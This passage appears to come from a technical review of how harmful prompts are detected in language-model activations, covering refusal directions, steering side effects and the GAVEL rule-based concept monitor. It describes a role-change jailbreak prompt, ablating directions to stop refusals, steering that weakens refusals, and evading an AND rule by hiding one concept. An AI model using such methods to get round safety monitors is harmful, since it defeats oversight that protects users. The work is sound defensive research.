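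The interaction also has to be strong relative to the noise. If w had a length of 0.1 instead of 1, the XOR direction would have to be (1, 1, −20). Noise of 0.05 in the third coordinate would shift the score by 1, the whole gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

A probe can fail to isolate a combination even when one direction separates it from everything else. Suppose that u = (2, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 0, 1), and that a developer trains a difference-of-means probe on ordinary prompts and on prompts with both concepts, without partial controls. The probe's direction is (2, 1, 1). Prompts with both concepts score 6 and ordinary ones score 0, so the halfway threshold is 3. A prompt with only A scores 4, so the probe wrongly flags it. The direction (0, 0, 1), with a suitable threshold, would flag only the prompts with both concepts.

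A linear probe may fail on a combined harm because of its training data, or because the model never computed the combination or computed it too weakly. A probe that succeeds with one model may also fail with another.

### The debate over XOR in language models

In his post, Marks tested whether models compute such combinations when they have no obvious need for them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when a model represents two features linearly, it often represents their XOR as well. Marks thought this very unlikely and set out to disprove it. He gave Llama-2-13B statements about which country a city is in. Half were negated with "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". He then trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

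Marks found that Shah was right. Probes could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was true, although knowing this seems useless for predicting text. Since XOR equals a + b − 2ab, a separate direction x for XOR is equivalent to an interaction term of −2x. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% that an OR detector gets, so the XOR direction seems to result from training. The statements were about geography, so the experiment shows that interaction terms can exist but not that a model has the ones a harm detector needs.

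This finding suggests that a detector for A trained only on prompts without B may work less well when B is present. On the training prompts, A and "A XOR B" are identical, so the detector learns a mixture of both directions. Suppose A moves activations by 1 along one axis and A XOR B moves them by s along another. The difference of means is then (1, s), and adding A to a prompt without B raises the score by 1 + s². If the prompt already contains B, adding A makes A XOR B false, so the score rises by only 1 − s². If s is 1, the score doesn't change, and the detector cannot detect A on prompts that contain B. If s is 0.5, the rise shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75, which may still be enough.

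Real probes often work on new kinds of data, which suggests that s is usually small. In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked fine on the "Bob" statements, although probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements. The individual features also accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did.

The replies were divided on how general the effect is. One reader tried a different model with Amazon reviews and got above 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, though he had low confidence in this result. Another passed made-up features through small random networks and found that XOR was readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. A third suggested that attention heads which help compute both A and B have to divide their attention when both are present, which slightly changes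 how A is represented. This would produce a small but consistent w even if the model did not use it.

Models can't make every combination of concepts separable by a single direction. One reader proved that making the XOR of every subset of n concepts readable takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 26 concepts that is about 8,000, more than the 5,120 in Llama-2-13B.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers an explanation based on a toy network. Newgas trained the network, which has a layer of 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 yes-or-no inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Nearly every neuron ended up with one of two weights on each input, one positive and one negative, so there are four types of neuron for any pair of inputs. The table shows their approximate outputs for weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and an offset of 0.05, with negative results set to zero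 and interference from other inputs ignored.

| a | b | N1 (+, +) | N2 (+, −) | N3 (−, +) | N4 (−, −) | AND: 4(N1 + N4 − N2 − N3) | XOR: 6.7(N2 + N3) − 13.3·N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network learned only AND, but a probe can also read XOR and every other rule for two inputs from the same neurons, with some error. Reading XOR takes weights of up to 13.3, while reading A alone takes none above 4. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe will tend to learn A itself, which would explain why probes still work on new data.

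Such by-products don't have to take up many neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which each neuron reads from a random subset of the inputs and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that read from both A and B gives an estimate of "A and B". If few inputs are active at once, this takes far fewer neurons than one per pair. But the guarantee applies only to very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, one term in the simplest version of the bound is already about 25 billion.

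Computing combinations also takes many more neurons than storing them. According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), a layer can store m yes-or-no results in roughly log m neurons, but a network flexible enough to compute any chosen set of m ANDs needs at least about √m. Ignoring constants, a million results would take about 20 neurons to store and at least about 1,000 to compute. A model may therefore have room to store violence, privacy and many other concepts without computing what each pair means together.

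A combination can also be readable by accident. Shi and colleagues report that even some networks with random weights make every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Such an accidental signal may be too weak for a harm detector to distinguish from noise on new prompts.

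## Several safety directions and their effects on one another

Since Arditi and colleagues described a single refusal direction, other researchers have found many more directions that affect whether and how a model refuses. If a model represented safety with only one number, a detector could not tell violence from a privacy violation, let alone detect what the two mean together. It is less clear how separate these directions are. The studies below tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters on ordinary harmful requests and *jailbreaks* (prompts worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse). They did not test combined harms.

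### What safety training changes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model's activations before and after extra safety training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions. The average harmfulness of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

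For each layer, they fitted a linear map Wx + b that predicts the activation after training from the activation x before it. The part of the change that depends on the prompt is (W − I)x, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this change into separate terms:

(W − I)x = σ1(v1·x)u1 + σ2(v2·x)u2 + …

Each term multiplies the old activation's component along a direction v by σ and shifts the activation by that amount along u. The v directions are *orthogonal* (at right angles to one another). The terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and Pan and colleagues call v1 the dominant direction.

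The squares of the σ values show how many directions matter. If the σ values were 6, 2 and 1, their squares would be 36, 4 and 1, so the first direction would account for 88% of the change and the first two for 98%. When Pan and colleagues trained the model on example refusals, one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number needed was highest around layer 20.

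To find out what a direction responds to, they traced its reading back to the words of a prompt. Their example prompt tells the model that it is a version of ChatGPT without safety rules, asks for a fictional study of how online communities promote divisive ideologies, and tells the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". The last column of the table shows how strongly each direction contributes to the dominant direction at layer 25, averaged over the training prompts.

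| Direction at layer 14 | Words it responds to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| dominant | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| fifth | "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The smaller directions respond to the style of a jailbreak, not to kinds of harm such as violence or privacy violations. The fictional framing makes refusal less likely, much as mentioning a novel lowered the weapons request's score in the earlier example. The sixth direction seems quite specific. When Pan and colleagues removed it, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks that combine an imaginary scene with a demand for a cheerful opening, but it still refused other jailbreaks.

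Some of the smaller directions also predicted refusal on their own. At each layer, the best of the first 100 was almost as accurate as a conventional refusal direction, although the two were nearly orthogonal. Choosing the best of 100 inflates this result, but directions taken straight from the trained model's activations failed the same test, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pan and colleagues conclude that the conventional direction is a blend of several others.

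This method shows only what the extra training changed. If the model could already recognise threats or leaked addresses, the training didn't need to teach it to do so, so the model may have a privacy direction even though none appears in the table. The decomposition also produces orthogonal directions whatever the data, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the model treats them as separate.

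### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a *concept cone*. It contains every direction of the form

r = λ1b1 + λ2b2 + … + λNbN

where the b vectors are orthogonal and no λ is negative. With b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (0, 1), for example, the cone is the top right quarter of the plane. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it, while (1, −0.5) lies outside because it would push against b2.

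Every direction in a refusal cone should make the model refuse more when added and less when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it. As they added dimensions, more of these directions had little effect on refusal, especially in the smaller models. The larger models may do better because they have more room for separate directions. Activations have 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

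All the directions in a five-dimensional cone control the same behaviour, and the search did not assign any of them a meaning such as violence or privacy, so the cone does not mean that the model distinguishes five kinds of harm. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

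### Why orthogonal directions can affect one another

If two directions are orthogonal, removing one from an activation leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers because they are nonlinear. Suppose an activation is (x, y) = (1, 1), where x and y are the readings along the two directions, and the next layer adds max(0, x + y − 1) to y. Then y rises from 1 to 2. Removing the first direction before that layer makes the activation (0, 1), so the layer adds nothing and y stays at 1, half its value without the removal.

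Wollschläger and colleagues took a difference-of-means refusal direction and a second refusal direction orthogonal to it, and ran 128 harmful instructions through a small Gemma model. Removing either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing, and each still affected refusal more than a random direction did. Removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, although the gains levelled off after about four. The test gives better evidence of separate mechanisms than orthogonality does, but it covers only one kind of intervention and only at the prompt's last token.

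### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues gave their directions clearer meanings by computing one for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets contain requests that a model should refuse for safety or policy reasons, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Four contain requests that the model can't properly answer, for instance because information is missing or the user treats it as a human being. The last set comes from XSTest. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts from the set and on 32 harmless prompts. The table shows some of the cosines between these directions in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

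| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| general safety and unqualified professional advice | 0.51 |
| general safety and treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| general safety and incomplete questions | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete questions | −0.06 |

Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.95, so most of the differences between directions for different kinds of prompt are too large to be sampling noise. The directions for harmful requests are fairly similar to one another and differ most from the directions for requests that are merely unanswerable.

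Cosines like these can overstate or understate how much two harms have in common. Suppose two unrelated harms have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and harmless prompts average (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5 because both comparisons use the same harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues shared one pool of harmless prompts across ten of their 11 sets. Now suppose that a single mechanism shifts all harmful prompts by (1, 0, 0), while the topics of two datasets add (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). The cosine is 0.8, below 1 because the topics differ.

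Topic does not seem to explain most of these differences. Each kind of refusal covered many of the 18 topics that Joad and colleagues identified, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets. They also had a language model rewrite prompts to keep the topic but change the reason for refusing. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the new direction made 26 of 50 refusals cite a lack of ability, up from 6. The other five rewritings had much smaller effects or none; one raised refusals on safety grounds only from 26 to 30.

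Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts of each kind that it normally refuses. It still refused at most 15% of the prompts in each of the six safety sets, but 34% of the incomplete questions and 45% of the prompts in each of the other three sets of unanswerable prompts. The direction therefore accounts for most refusals of harmful requests, but doesn't explain a large share of the other refusals.

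The researchers also used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 entries, out of 16,384, whose activity differed most between refused and answered prompts. At each of the three layers they examined, nearly 900 entries appeared on all 11 lists. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share most of their entries, with a smaller number specific to things like legal disclaimers. However, 1,000 is a large number of entries to list, and if far fewer really distinguish refused from answered prompts, the rest of each list could overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal.

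A shared entry may also mean different things on different sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled each entry based on the prompts that activated it most. It labelled one entry "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data, but "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime (doxxing means publishing somebody's private details).

### Kinds of harm before the refusal

Joad and colleagues read activations just before the model's answer, where refusal shows up more clearly than harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues, who distinguished refusal from harmfulness, report that harmfulness directions taken from the end of the user's instruction differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This would help explain why refusals look uniform even if the model represents different harms separately. A detector meant to distinguish a threat from a privacy violation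 should therefore probably read activations at the end of the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues also scored prompts for harmfulness by comparing each activation h at the end of the instruction with the averages of known examples:

score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

The harmfulness score was averaged over all layers. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness score high, while persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered both.

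The score can serve as a detector that flags any prompt above zero. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked on a Qwen model, it caught 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe prompts. On plainly worded harmful requests that the models had answered, it caught 93.9% for Llama 2 but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen. The activations often contain the information needed to detect harm, but a single score doesn't extract it reliably.

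### Side effects of steering

Steering a model towards a seemingly unrelated behaviour can change how it responds to harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Each vector is the average difference in activations between two answers to multiple-choice questions, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They then gave six models 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreak wording.

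Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without jailbreak wording, the share usually changed by less than 15 points, but it rose from 4% to 42% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Li and colleagues steered towards self-awareness.

The angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction may explain how the vector affects refusal. Adding m times a steering vector v changes the reading along the refusal direction r̂ by m(r̂·v). If v has length one and a cosine of −0.3 with r̂, steering with m = 1.5 lowers the refusal reading by 0.45, whatever behaviour v was meant to produce. In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different steering vectors changed the rate of harmful answers, but it explained only 2% in the smallest model,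 a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. These figures come from the jailbreak wording that showed the clearest effect, so the relationship may be weaker for other wordings.

The effect was also stronger in the larger Qwen models. For each unit of steering strength, a 0.1 increase in cosine was associated with a drop in harmful answers of about 19 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model and about 13 points in the 7-billion-parameter model.

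Steering towards anti-LGBTQ views, one of the behaviours that involves fairness, made models less likely to answer harmful requests, and the steering vector pointed partly along the refusal direction. If the effect is roughly linear, a developer who steered the other way to reduce this prejudice would weaken the model's refusals. Li and colleagues' overall rates combine harassment, disinformation, privacy violations and other risks, so we can't tell from them whether steering weakens protection against one of these more than another.

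### How far the side effect can be separated out

If one component of a steering vector causes the damage to safety, a developer could remove that component and keep the rest. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried this on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They compared removing the standard refusal direction from each vector with removing a learned direction. They trained the learned direction to restore refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping the intended behaviour close to what the original vector produced. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

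| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid about 45% of the damage in the larger Qwen model, but only about 15% in the other two. This seems at odds with the strong correlations that Li and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that vectors overlapping with the refusal direction also tend to overlap with other directions that matter for safety. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction would then predict the damage well, even though that direction did not cause most of it.

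The learned direction worked much better, and Li and Kasneci report that it preserved the intended behaviours with little increase in false refusals. However, both Qwen models were safer than they were without steering. The training objective rewards extra refusals of harmful requests, so the method increased safety as well as separating out a side effect.

A steering vector's intended effect can't be fully separated from its effect on refusal when refusing less is part of the intended behaviour. Suppose the second coordinate measures refusal, and both the behaviour and its steering vector point along (0.8, −0.6). Removing the second coordinate from the steering vector leaves (0.8, 0), which produces only 64% of the original effect. Sycophancy may have this problem, since it involves going along with the user, but it was not among the three behaviours tested.

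### Steering by several principles at once

A developer may want to adjust several kinds of safety together, for example by making a model more careful about crime without changing how it handles hate speech. This is difficult when the two directions are nearly parallel. If both have length one and their cosine is c, adding α times the crime direction and β times the hate-speech direction changes the readings by

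crime: α + cβ

hate speech: cα + β

The cosine between the crime and hate-speech directions in Gemma is 0.917, so adding one unit of each raises both readings by 1.917, nearly twice the intended amount. To raise the crime reading by 1 and leave the hate-speech reading unchanged, a developer would need to add 6.3 units of the crime direction and subtract 5.8 units of the hate-speech direction. The combined vector is about 2.5 times as long as the one needed to raise the crime reading by 1 without holding the hate-speech reading fixed. For the general-safety and incomplete-question directions, whose cosine is 0.127, the developer would need to add 1.02 units of the first and subtract 0.13 units of the second.

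Longer vectors are a problem because, as Pan and colleagues note, pushing activations too far along a direction makes the model's text worse. The calculation also ignores nonlinear effects in later layers. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering worked less well when it targeted several behaviours at once.

### One mechanism or several

These results could come from distinct mechanisms, or from one mechanism that looks different in different datasets. For the refusal of harmful requests, the evidence mostly favours a shared mechanism. Removing one direction eliminates nearly all such refusals in Gemma, and steering along any of the 11 directions has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. The main evidence against a shared mechanism comes from Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several directions that affected refusal but hardly affected one another.

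Refusals of unanswerable requests seem to rely partly on something other than the safety direction, since many still occur when that direction is removed. Recognising harm also seems to involve more than one direction, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the category of risk. But a violence direction and a privacy direction could differ only because the prompts are about different subjects. Testing this would require harmless prompts on the same subjects, such as a history question about violence or a request to correct one's own address.

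### Why several directions do not make an interaction

Even if a model had a perfectly separate direction for every safety dimension, this would not mean that it represented their combinations. Reading k directions and adding up the weighted scores gives

c1(v1·h) + … + ck(vk·h) = (c1v1 + … + ckvk)·h

A weighted sum of scores along several directions is itself a score along a single direction. Even with separate directions for peanut recipes, peanut allergies, milk recipes and milk allergies, the sum still fails on the two-allergy example unless the activation contains an interaction term. The separate scores are more useful when a nonlinear rule combines them, such as one that flags a prompt only if the peanut recipe and peanut allergy scores are both above their thresholds.

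A concept cone does not represent an interaction either, because its directions are alternative ways of producing the same behaviour and none of them represents two concepts occurring together. The finding that orthogonal directions affect each other in later layers is more suggestive of an interaction, because the function max(0, x + y − 1) in the earlier example is an AND of x and y. But the finding shows only that later layers mix the two directions, not that they compute a combination relevant to harm.

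An interaction term can be measured directly. It takes the average activations for four kinds of prompt, with both concepts, with only A, with only B and with neither:

w = h(both) − h(A only) − h(B only) + h(neither)

The experiments above compared one kind of prompt with harmless prompts or steered the activations, so they did not measure w for any pair of safety dimensions. For the peanut example, the four groups would be the peanut recipe for the allergic child, the peanut recipe for a child without allergies, plain rice for the allergic child, and plain rice for a child without allergies. Repeating the calculation on new prompts would show whether w is larger than the noise and keeps the same direction.

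## Separate concept detectors joined by logical rules

Joining scores with a logical rule instead of adding them solves the two-allergy example. Suppose a developer has a *concept detector*, a probe trained to recognise one named concept, for each recipe and each allergy. The rule "(peanut recipe AND peanut allergy) OR (milk recipe AND milk allergy)" classifies all four prompts correctly, even if the model's activations contain no interaction term.

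Rozenfeld and colleagues built their GAVEL system on this principle. They took the idea from computer security, where organisations share written rules for recognising attacks and can read, edit and combine them.

### How GAVEL works

GAVEL has 23 concepts. Seven are instructions to the user, such as clicking a link, and three are tasks for the model, such as creating content. Six are behaviours, such as threatening somebody, and seven are topics, such as taxation.

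For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts that evoke it, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. When the researchers fed these texts to the model they wanted to monitor, its activations reflected the concept only weakly. They therefore told the model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, such as making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This made the concepts easier to classify than asking for a revision without naming the concept.

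For each token, GAVEL takes the attention contribution from each layer in a run of middle and late layers and joins these vectors end to end. With 14 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, for example, this gives 57,344 numbers per token. A small recurrent network takes five tokens at a time, processes them in order, and outputs a separate probability for each concept, so several probabilities can be high at once.

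GAVEL then keeps a record of which concepts have appeared in a window of recent tokens. In the experiments, the window covered the whole conversation. Each rule is a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs over this record. The phishing rule is

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

where "click" and "provide" mean telling somebody to click on something or to provide information. Suppose a user asks for help writing to a bank's customers, and the model's answer develops as follows.

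| What the model is writing | New concepts in the record | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|
| advice on the tone that banks use | none | no |
| the opening of an email from "your bank's security team" | create content | no |
| a demand to follow a link within 24 hours | click | yes |
| a request for the customer's date of birth | provide, personal information | yes |

The rule fires when the model reaches the link, before it finishes the email. The developer can then have the system stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations. A reviewer can also see which concepts set off the rule and where they appeared.

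As written, the rule should also flag a dentist's email that asks patients to click a link to confirm an appointment. Yet Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false positives for phishing on 500 harmless conversations about related subjects. Either those conversations contained few such emails, or the detectors respond to something narrower than the concepts they are named after.

### How well it detects misuse

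The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The researchers set aside 50 of the harmful conversations for choosing thresholds. The table shows averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the detector doesn't flag.

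| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | 0% |
| classifier trained on whole kinds of misuse | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's text classifier | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 69% | 0% |
| CAST, which projects onto a direction | 0.68 | 59% | 60% |

The classifier in the second row is the most useful comparison because it also reads attention outputs but learns each kind of misuse as a whole. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. CAST is the closest to a one-direction detector, but its threshold seems to have been part of the problem, because on phishing it flagged 80% of the harmless conversations despite an AUROC of 0.89.

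GAVEL's false-positive rate varies between tests. For e-commerce scams, the paper gives 0%, 4% and 14% in different tables. GAVEL also flagged 0.8% of the ordinary conversations in one collection and 8.8% of those in UltraChat, a collection of chats with an AI assistant. The UltraChat rate, about one in eleven harmless chats, is too high for a public service that interrupts flagged conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so performance on real misuse could be worse.

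When Rozenfeld and colleagues replaced the attention outputs with MLP activations, average recall fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, and the false positive rate on harmless data rose from 1% to 20.4%. More than half of the drop in recall came from racist content, where recall fell from 100% to 31%.

GPT-4, given a description of each kind of misuse, and GAVEL both averaged about 94% recall on the plain conversations. When attackers surrounded the harmful text with harmless chatter, GPT-4's recall fell to 55% or lower for every kind of misuse, while GAVEL's stayed at 86% or above. But when attackers told the scam-writing model to avoid detection, GPT-4 caught 91% of tax scams and GAVEL only 71%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might handle the added chatter better.

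Some of these tests involve combined harms. The clearest is covert advertising in medical advice, for which the rule is

healthcare AND (deception OR promotion) AND (building trust OR role play)

GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such conversations and flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The harmless conversations for racist content resemble partial controls, since they ask about the culture or history of ethnic groups without the hate. But the paper describes no controls that keep the hate or the threat and change the topic. For example, the rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation", but without threats about other subjects, there is no way to tell from the test whether the taxation detector contributes anything.

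### Training on one concept at a time

Each training text is labeled with only one concept, and the classifier is trained to give every other concept a probability of zero. This lets developers add a concept without writing examples that combine it with the others. But the labels are sometimes wrong, because a threat such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" is also a demand for money. And if two concepts together add an interaction term to the activations, the training data won't include its effect.

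Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that the classifier still works when concepts overlap. They report that 54% of the malicious dialogues GAVEL detected had tokens with several active concepts. An appendix gives the same percentage for all evaluated dialogues, including harmless ones, so it is unclear which group the figure describes.

Either way, the classifier could assign more than one concept to a token, even though it was trained on single concepts. Nobody labelled the concepts in the test conversations token by token, so it is unknown whether the overlapping labels were correct. GAVEL also may not have needed the overlaps. It records concepts across the whole conversation, so a rule can fire when its concepts appear on tokens far apart, and the overlapping concepts may not belong to that rule.

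A direct test would compare the threat detector's recall on threatening conversations with and without a payment request. If recall were lower when a payment request was present, the detector would perform worse on the conversations that a rule for threats and payments has to catch.

### How errors add up

Suppose two detectors each have 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both to fire catches 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the prompts that contain both concepts and flags 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those that contain neither. Compared with one detector alone, the rule has about five points less recall and one-twentieth as many false alarms on prompts that contain neither concept.

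The rule reduces false positives much less on partial controls. If a prompt contains a peanut recipe but no allergy, the recipe detector should fire, so the rule needs only a false positive from the allergy detector to flag the prompt. The rule therefore flags 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of such prompts, almost as many as the allergy detector would flag alone.

Recall falls as a rule requires more concepts. If each detector has 95% recall and the detectors' errors are independent, a rule that needs five concepts catches 0.95⁵ = 77% of the harmful prompts. GAVEL's rules often accept any of several concepts for one part, which recovers some recall but adds false alarms. For example, the romance-scam rule accepts any of eight concepts as the request for action. If each of those eight detectors had a 5% false-positive rate, again with independent errors, at least one would fire on 34% of inputs that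 contained none of the eight concepts.

False alarms also accumulate across rules. If ten independent rules each flag 1% of harmless inputs, at least one rule will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of them. Nine such rules would give 8.6%, close to the 8.8% that GAVEL flagged on UltraChat.

Errors also accumulate over time, because a single mistake puts a concept in the record for the rest of the window. A detector that is wrong on one five-token segment in 10,000 would make at least one mistake in 9.5% of conversations with 1,000 segments.

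All of this assumes independent errors, but concept detectors that use the same activations probably make some of the same mistakes. An unusual dialect or subject could mislead several at once. If each detector errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table uses this formula for the two detectors above, with the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

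| Correlation | AND: prompts with both concepts caught | AND: false alarms on prompts with neither | OR: false alarms on prompts with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 92.6% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Correlated errors between detectors improve an AND rule's recall but remove most of its advantage on false alarms. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the false alarm rate, to 0.73%. Across a set of rules, however, correlated errors lower the combined false alarm rate. If ten rules with 1% false positives all made the same mistakes, the set would flag only 1% of harmless inputs.

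An attacker can also get past an AND rule by hiding just one of the required concepts from its detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues think this would be difficult, because a scam without the threat may not work, but they leave the attack for future research.

GAVEL can also give each rule a graded score, the geometric mean of its concepts' probabilities. A missing concept lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, compared with an average of 0.63.

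### Concept vectors made from stories

Writing and checking data for each concept takes work, which limits how many rules a developer can support. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work in *From Stories to Features*. They supplied a short description of each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as physical violence and physical safety. Language models then invented situations and wrote two versions of each story, one for each side of the pair. The vector for each pair is the difference between the two sides' mean activations. The approximately two million stories cost roughly $500.

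The two stories share a setting and characters, so subtracting their averages removes much of the topic, which is an advantage over comparing a violence dataset with general instructions. With 128 stories per side, the vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, depending on the model.

The AUROC measures how well a vector separates violent stories from safe ones. A logical rule requires more, because its violence detector must also give low scores to prompts that are neither, such as those about tax returns or gardening.

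Scherbakov and colleagues also ran the vectors on real chats and web pages and had a language model check the highest-scoring texts. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and about 99% had at least 16. The vectors can therefore find real examples, but this test doesn't measure how many they miss or how many false alarms they would raise at a fixed threshold. Specialised coding and adversarial safety behaviours had the fewest confirmed examples, which is discouraging for harm detection.

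The researchers also warn that a high score can come from a nearby or correlated direction. Two detectors could then fire on the same concept, so a rule requiring both "threat" and "coercion" might add little to either detector alone.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The sparse autoencoders that Joad and colleagues used find directions without a list of concepts. They encode an activation h as a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then try to rebuild h:

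z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each number in z is a *feature*, and the corresponding column of W₂ is its direction. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Someone then has to name the features after training.

The penalty can affect how the features represent combinations. Suppose the dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5. If two concepts often occur together in this proportion, training therefore favours one feature for the pair. Such a feature might help detect a common combined harm, but a rare combination is unlikely to get one.

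*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) notes that a broad property such as safety may instead be split among several features. Rozenfeld and colleagues chose not to use sparse autoencoders because they are expensive to train and may not find the concepts a policy needs.

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, tested ways around the splitting problem. They represented each concept by one feature, by a weighted sum of several features, or by a small decision tree, which can require some features and exclude others. A tree for hate speech could detect slurs and stereotypes but exclude educational text. They measured the following balanced accuracies with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on BeaverTails, an ordinary safety dataset with 14 categories of harm.

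| How the system represents each category | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| most active feature, without their method | 57.9% |
| one selected feature | 73.4% |
| several features | 79.2% |
| decision tree | 83.0% |

Each logical rule in this test only marked a category as unsafe, so together the rules amount to an OR. The improvement therefore came from recognising the categories better, not from combining them. The comparison also lacks a plain linear probe on the model's activations, so it can't show whether the sparse autoencoder was worth using.

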